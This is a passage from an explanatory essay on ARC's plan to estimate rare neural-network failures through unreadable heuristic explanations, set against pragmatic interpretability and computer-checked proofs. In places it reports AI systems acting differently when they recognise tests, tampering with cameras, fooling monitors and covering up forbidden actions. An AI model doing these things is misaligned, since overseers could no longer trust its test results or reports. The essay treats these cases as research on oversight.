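"Reasonable" here means that the running time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. This limit is loose enough to allow advice whose length is the square of the number of weights, which would be useless for a large network. But ARC thinks advice only slightly longer than the circuit is probably enough.

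The conjecture allows the verifier some mistakes because a reason can make a coincidence likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose a circuit with n = 10 leaves its first ten bits alone and scrambles the other twenty. Now only 1,024 cases matter, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the circuit has the property with a probability of about 37 percent. If it does have the property, the untouched bits are the only reason. The verifier has to accept this reason for circuits that have the property, so it will also accept it for some that don't. If the second condition covered all random circuits that lack the property, instead of 99 percent of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that every puzzle without a solution has a short proof that no solution exists.

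Refuting the conjecture would require showing that no such verifier exists. ARC's researchers write that this might make them lose faith that neural networks can be explained in their sense, and change research direction. The conjecture may be impossible to prove even if it is true. They suspect that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. The conjecture as stated could also fail for less interesting reasons. Hilton says ARC would have to abandon it if random reversible circuits often had the property, since the property would then no longer be a coincidence. ARC would also revise it if someone found a clever verifier that relied on sampling.

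Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a step toward applying the conjecture to neural networks. A property needs an explanation only if random networks usually lack it, so they studied when a wide network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they showed that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a standard Gaussian is zero.

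The ordinary ReLU fails this test because its average output is about 0.40. By their formula, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In a deep network, all inputs end up looking much the same. Subtracting 0.40 from the ReLU's output makes the correlation fall instead. If it starts at 0.50, it drops to 0.43 after one layer, 0.36 after two and eventually almost zero.

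For networks of this second kind, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new coincidence, in which no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. With 20 independent outputs, each input has about a one-in-a-million chance of making them all negative, so about 95 inputs in a set of 100 million should do so. If none does, the weights should contain something unusual. They argue that if no verifier could recognize it, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and that we should expect them inside AI models. So far this is only a baseline for random weights. It leaves out the unmodified ReLU and, for most activation functions, requires the width to grow exponentially with the depth.

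### Weights as a compressed file

Even if a short explanation always exists, researchers still have to decide what form it takes. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is estimating the outputs of random networks, because every network starts out random. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, is updating the advice each time training changes the weights. ARC's leading idea is that the advice should describe a more structured distribution, from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw.

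Hilton's logic circuit shows how this could work. It is very unusual among circuits with its layout, but typical of those whose bottom half is a negated copy of the top half, with the two halves joined by an OR. An estimator given this structure can treat the remaining choices as coin flips and still work out that the output is always TRUE.

A description of the class also compresses the circuit, since it leaves fewer bits to specify. In 2025, ARC turned this into a two-step proposal. The first step is to find an estimator that needs no advice and works for any program that can't be compressed. The second is to use a compressed version of the program as the advice. The estimator checks that the short version quickly rebuilds the original, then analyzes the short version instead. The reasoning is that any structure that would make the estimate wrong could also be used to shorten the program,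 so a program that can't be shortened has no such structure.

Michael Winer, who wrote ARC's June 2026 overview of its agenda, relates this to sophistication, which measures how much structure a string has. Its definition splits a description of the string into two parts. The first part specifies a set that contains the string, and the second picks the string out of that set. Sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest first part for which the second part looks random. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string, counts randomness as well as structure. A thousand coin flips therefore have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 1,000 bits but very little sophistication.

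For the thousand coin flips, the set is all strings of that length, which takes only a few bits to specify, so the sophistication is close to zero. If the last 500 bits repeat the first 500, the complexity falls to about 500 bits, but the sophistication is still low because "the two halves match" is a short description. A trained language model would presumably have high sophistication, since specifying the set of networks that have learned the same information requires writing down that information.

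A short explanation can take too long to compute. The game-playing network AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce every weight. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore very low. But the short program that reproduces the weights has to repeat all of the training, which an estimator can't do with a budget of a few thousand runs of the network. Winer suggests that the advice might instead be a series of programs, from a short, very slow one to longer, faster ones.

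ARC has its own counterexample to the proposal as first stated. A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a network first applies such a function to its stored weights, then uses the results as its real weights. The results could follow a simple pattern while the stored weights looked like noise. Compressing the stored weights would require reversing the function, so the advice should describe the results instead. Few people would build such a network, but the example shows that the useful pattern may be in something the network calculates from its weights, and the proposal gives no general way to find out what. It is also unclear whether a program running alongside training would have time to find the compression.

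### Why the explanation has to be built during training

The structure of a finished network could be completely hidden. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equally long programs with the same behavior it came from. Scrambling of this kind would make finished weights hopeless to analyze, though its existence wouldn't mean that ordinary training produces it. Still, a method meant to catch deceptive models can't assume that the structure is easy to find.

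ARC hopes to avoid this problem by building the advice during training, so that it includes whatever the model learns. Winer gives the example of a model that has learned that a chemical would make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. Humans who don't know about the harm to the ozone layer might approve a plan to use it. An estimator whose advice includes this fact would count the plan as a catastrophe. Winer accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is known to be honest.

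The plan also fits the idea of compression, because a record of how training produced the weights is one kind of short description of them. Winer sees a connection but says ARC doesn't fully understand it.

Developers often start from a model they already have, which creates a practical difficulty. Matolcsi asked what would happen if ARC finished its method while a company was only doing further training on an old model whose original training nobody had monitored. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position in early 2025, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch, which would be enormously expensive for the largest models.

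### Facts that come from the world

Matolcsi worried most that an explanation has to accept some things as brute facts, which Matolcsi calls empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what people wrote. The full explanation would include the 2008 election and everything that led to it, and none of that is in the network. But if an explanation may accept "Obama follows Barack", it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and then it would be no help against deception.

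ARC's small networks avoid this problem because their tasks, such as finding the second largest of ten random numbers, are purely mathematical and don't depend on facts about the outside world. One of ARC's researchers replied to Matolcsi that explaining networks would be valuable even before anyone had dealt with empirical regularities. Matolcsi answered that any method for arbitrary networks would run into them. After discussing it with colleagues, the researcher agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid the question, because any model capable enough to be worrying will have learned from real data.

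The only exception they could think of was estimating the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe on a precisely defined distribution of inputs, and they didn't find it compelling. Defining the inputs with a generative network, which turns random numbers into realistic text, would make the whole question mathematical. But that network would also have learned from real text, so explaining it would raise the same problem.

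In a 2026 reply, Winer separates the data from the model. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework rather than with relationships, so it has to be measured. Winer thinks we can safely learn about the data from samples, because nothing has optimized nature to deceive us. But training has optimized the model's weights very heavily to look good to us, and possibly to fool us. On this view, researchers may sample the data but still have to deduce the model's behavior from its structure.

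This can also be more efficient than ordinary testing. In Winer's simplest case, the input is a single number from a Gaussian with a known spread but an unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the model's average output over the resulting Gaussian. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails whenever the input is above 3, which has a probability of 0.00135. With 100 samples, counting failures gives a typical error of about 2.7 times the true probability, and the count is usually zero. Estimating the mean first reduces the typical error to about a third of the true probability.

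The improvement comes from assuming that the inputs are Gaussian. If they follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and spread, the true probability is about five times higher. A hundred samples would usually distinguish the two, but distributions that differ only far out in the tail can look the same in any sample of practical size. Winer acknowledges that the method needs some prior assumption about the inputs and that ARC has spent very little time on the problem. The separation is also less clear in practice. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data. Models also increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, which is not a product of nature in Winer's sense.

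Christiano has also given a clearer answer about which facts are brute. In 2025, ARC expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was alarming because there was no obvious reason not to treat "the model tells the truth" the same way. ARC now expects to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. An estimator should be able to deduce how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* includes an equally ambitious example: estimating, without having them play, how often one chess-playing network would beat another.

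Christiano's rule is to prefer explanations that use simple facts about the world. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation should instead derive it from many simpler facts. Some data has no simpler description, but Christiano expects planning, memory and inference to have one. The rule is reasonable, but ARC hasn't tested it. Christiano wants to test it once ARC can explain networks that learn in a closed environment, such as a Python interpreter.

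### Progress on trained networks

ARC's most developed attempt with trained weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and only the second is trained. The task is to estimate the network's average output over Gaussian inputs at least as well as sampling does.

ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because training can produce second-layer weights that make high-order cumulants matter more than the low-order ones the method tracks. ARC instead approximates the network's final sum by a polynomial in the inputs, with a table of coefficients for each degree. An infinite series of products of these tables gives the cumulants of the final sum, which in turn give the average output.

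The tables are the advice. They take too much computation for the estimator to produce, but they fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer is wide enough for the accuracy required. With 100 inputs, for example, the table for degree three has a million entries, so the hidden layer would need around a million neurons. ARC believes that a program could learn the tables during training, which would make them a real case of unreadable advice that records what training did.

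The other half of the problem is adding up the series. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was huge compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for layers that were merely large. Even a complete solution would cover only two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a first layer that stays random. ARC also warned that the algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

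A similar gap between random and trained weights exists in an even simpler problem, estimating the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. ARC has solved this for random weights, but in 2025 it didn't know whether the estimator would need advice at all for learned weights. Random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, were also unsolved. Recurrent networks matter for the compression proposal because they can in principle run any program, so an estimator for random ones might extend to all other networks through their compressed versions.

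Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of plugging structure into an estimator. Winer writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Little seems to have changed since June. On 12 November 2026, the newest post on ARC's list was still Winer's overview. In the discussion of the August announcement of his return, Christiano said that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the ones in *AlgZoo* would be a huge milestone. One reader replied that they had derived the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights. The code is private, and the reported figure matches a sampled one to all six decimal places. Independent samples would almost never agree that closely, so the method probably categorized the errors in the same samples instead of deducing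 how often they occur.

Language models are much further from being explained this way. *Returning to ARC* describes giving GPT-5.6 math problems generated by a simple rule. Anyone can measure how often it solves them, but nobody can predict that rate from its weights. Christiano is optimistic partly because people have found thousands of surprising patterns in mathematics by hand and have reliably managed to explain them by hand. If gradient descent can find much more complicated patterns, perhaps it can also find their explanations. If this is wrong, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027.

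## What is lost when no person can read the explanation?

If ARC's plan works, a developer will have a failure probability, the algorithm that calculated it, and an explanation of perhaps a trillion numbers that nobody can read. Researchers who study circuits usually hope an explanation will also help them notice problems that nobody was looking for, fix them, and show other people what went wrong.

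### Full understanding by an algorithm

ARC contrasts its aim, which it calls "full, algorithmic understanding", with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability research pursues. It prefers full understanding because a partial explanation can't rule out a disaster in the part it omits. The *AlgZoo* post describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

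Some people who work on interpretability also doubt that anyone could fully understand a large network. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 post by an OpenAI researcher, argues that if full understanding means being able to answer any question about an AI system, a person would have to hold all the detail the system has absorbed from the world, which is impossible. The commenter says that answering just one question, even with plenty of time, would also require all that detail, because the person must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. People could settle for good heuristic arguments, but the commenter has become less optimistic about those too. One difficulty is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one part off.

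Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the best recent evidence that people can read networks. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main function (counting positive and negative responses separately) and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Models with trillions of parameters gave similar results.

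Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, large networks are much less alien than ARC expects. But people can know what each neuron does without knowing how they all work together, as ARC's researchers found with the 432-parameter network. It would also take someone nearly six years to read a million neurons at one a minute, eight hours a day, and the 2 percent that nobody understands would still be 20,000 neurons.

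### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has one of the largest interpretability teams. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hoped for something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. Leading teams have since moved away from that goal.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the first big change in December 2025. The company's team was disappointed with progress on reverse-engineering whole networks and decided to work on practical safety problems, measuring its success on test tasks. The paper's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's safety tests because it had become good at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a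 direction in the model's activations linked to recognizing a test. When they subtracted it, the misbehavior rate rose to about 8 percent. This partly repaired the test, even though the researchers understood very little of the model.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding by comparing it to a debugger. A programmer can investigate a faulty program by printing a few values at a time and guessing, or can open a debugger and immediately see that several assumptions were wrong. The post also argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, particularly on future systems very different from today's. It admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

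ARC has something in common with both sides. Like the ambitious researchers, it thinks partial understanding isn't enough. But its main standard is how accurate an estimate is for a given amount of computation. That is a result on a task, and Google DeepMind wants people to judge even ambitious research by such results.

Anthropic's team has also moved in the pragmatic direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused on fully understanding networks' mechanisms, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now favors research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers can catch less by reading what a model writes. Both companies now put less effort into full understanding,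 whether or not a person does the understanding, and neither has adopted ARC's alternative.

### Problems that nobody has defined

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, goes back to the field's original motives, as a well-known 2021 paper on transformers described them. Years after training a model, people were still discovering abilities and harmful behaviors that they hadn't known about. Reverse-engineering might reveal new safety problems, and perhaps even anticipate those of future models. Google DeepMind's team still considers this a strength of interpretability tools. For example, researchers discovered that language models keep track of which people and places they know facts about. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a related point about science in general, that Newton could hardly have predicted what a theory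 of mechanics would be used for.

A tail estimate can't reveal a problem that nobody has asked about, because someone has to supply a test for the bad event and a distribution of inputs. Suppose Anthropic had used a perfect estimator to calculate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave on the company's test inputs. The estimate would have been close to zero, which would have been correct but very misleading. Somebody had to suspect that the model could recognize tests before they could ask a better question.

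As a partial answer, ARC suggests testing for the bad event with a group of AI systems that carefully investigate each output, instead of a written definition of harm. These systems are programs, so the probability that they raise an alarm is an exact mathematical quantity, even if nobody can write down the rule they follow. ARC also plans to search for input distributions that make failure more likely, which might find inputs that don't look like tests. But the investigators can flag only what they recognize as harmful, and a smarter model could learn to fool them.

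ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond in a vault. The cameras could show the diamond because it is there or because the AI has tampered with them. An explanation of why the footage normally looks good would include the presence of the diamond, so an algorithm might flag footage that looks good for some other reason. This could catch harms that nobody had listed, if they came about in an unusual way.

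If this idea worked, it would be a very good reply to researchers who want readable explanations. But according to ARC's June 2026 overview, written by Winer, nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold. Winer admits to being unable to even begin explaining how it would work. Winer also thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the choice of what to align a model to, meaning a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs. No short list of rules captures morality, so the function might score outputs by what the user would later judge to be good. It would then have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better.

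Reading a model's internals is one way people learn which events to define, and an estimate can be only as good as the definition of its event. Losing this is a more serious problem for ARC than whether its explanations deserve the word "understanding".

Reading also has limits. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment" but says that "failure to do so tells us little". Reading can therefore help people decide which failures to ask about, but they would still need something like ARC's estimate to show that those failures are rare.

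### Fixing a model and convincing other people

ARC wants to fix models by training them to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, without anyone needing to know which mechanism the training changed. Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* worries about such methods in general, because training against a warning signal rewards changes that hide the problem from that signal. Developers who understood the problem could fix its cause.

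Suppose training reduces the estimated probability of a rare failure from 10^-6 to 10^-9. If developers could read the explanation, they might see whether training had removed a dangerous trigger or only split it into pieces that the explanation no longer connected. If they can't read it, they have only the new estimate. ARC proposes making the estimator robust to this kind of training, but it hasn't yet tried this on a rare failure in a trained network.

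Developers may also have to explain a model's behavior to outsiders. Lindsey lists cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and sees a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* compares ARC's aim to bridge-building, where engineers must give quantitative physical reasons why a bridge will rarely fail. But a second engineer can check the bridge calculations and dispute an assumption. A regulator given an estimated failure probability of 10^-12 and a file of a trillion numbers could only check how well the method had done on events common enough to measure.

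A readable explanation can also convince people when it is wrong. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly warns that a tool that puts a model's internal states into words "can hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor".

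Surprise accounting has an advantage here. A story that doesn't make the network's behavior less surprising can't improve the score, however convincing it sounds.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Many philosophers think that only a person, or at least a mind, can understand something. Michael Strevens argued in *No Understanding Without Explanation* (2013) that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it. By that standard, ARC's researchers wouldn't understand a network just because they had a file that explained it. ARC uses "understanding" to mean an estimate with a low enough total surprise, so the dispute is partly about terminology. An estimator that met ARC's standard could still do some of what we expect from a person who understands, such as give accurate answers about situations that the explanation's author never considered, but it wouldn't notice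 when somebody asked it the wrong question.

Mathematicians and philosophers have had a similar argument since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases, too many for anyone to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that people must be able to survey a proof, and that mathematicians who accepted this one were relying on a kind of experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to check it, but that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer checked every logical step. This removed most of the remaining doubt but didn't make the proof easier to read.

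The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is a far more extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after finding it with the company's AI model, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release had no paper, only a four-page note and source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. DoNews' *AI破解黎曼猜想的真正核心，“Lean”到底是什么？* reports that the code has 175,187 files and about 17.4 million lines. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, the day after the release, two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran the proof through several independent checkers, and it passed.

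No person has read all of the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be shareable, be intelligible and give people understanding, so they wouldn't call this one a proof.

The result is useful even without a readable proof. According to DoNews, mathematicians have published more than a thousand statements that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof turns them into theorems. A readable proof may also follow. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the value of giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", and Landymore reports that Alpöge expects most of the current proof to be unnecessary. But an explanation of a language model might never shrink much, because it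 would have to cover a huge number of separate facts.

A more important difference is that later arguments can overturn a heuristic explanation but not a checked proof. In one of ARC's own examples, a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. ARC estimated that the average score was close to zero because it presumed that the scores were unrelated. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the scores cancel out almost as well as coin flips would over long ranges. Since November, a theorem has therefore supported the same estimate, which previously rested on a presumption.

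If nobody reads a checked proof, mathematicians lose insight but can still rely on the theorem. A heuristic explanation of a neural network is less secure, because someone could later point out an overlooked correlation that raises the estimated probability of failure from 10^-18 to 10^-9. If nobody reads the explanation, developers lose a chance to discover such omissions, as well as the insight.

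### Reading the question but not the explanation

In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians have traditionally been both telescope and astronomer. AI is separating the two roles. ARC's estimator could be the telescope, with people deciding where to point it. They would read the estimator and their question to it, but not the explanation.

Lean's users already work in a similar way. They don't need to read 17 million lines, but someone has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. With a neural network, people would read the estimator's code to see what it assumes by default, and they would examine the test for the bad event and the distribution of inputs.

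The question may be unreadable too. If a group of language models decides what counts as a catastrophe and a generative network produces the inputs, nobody can read either definition. People could try the test on examples and ask the models for their reasons, but that is still sampling and could miss a rare kind of harm that the models don't recognize.

Reading the estimator also gives less assurance than reading a proof checker. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, but an estimator accepts an explanation with a missing correlation and returns a different number. People would therefore also need to read the program that built the explanation during training. This may be feasible, since that program could be far shorter than the explanation.

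The estimator could also help people choose which parts of the explanation to read. They could delete each entry in turn, recalculate the estimate, and study the entries whose deletion changed it most. But this can fail even in a simple case. In the network that fails when 60 signals are all on, 30 of the signals duplicate the other 30. An explanation that lists all the duplicates gives a failure rate of about 10^-9. Deleting any one of them only halves the estimate, which people might overlook. Deleting all 30 would make the estimate a billion times too low. If the explanation had never listed the duplicates, no deletion would reveal them.
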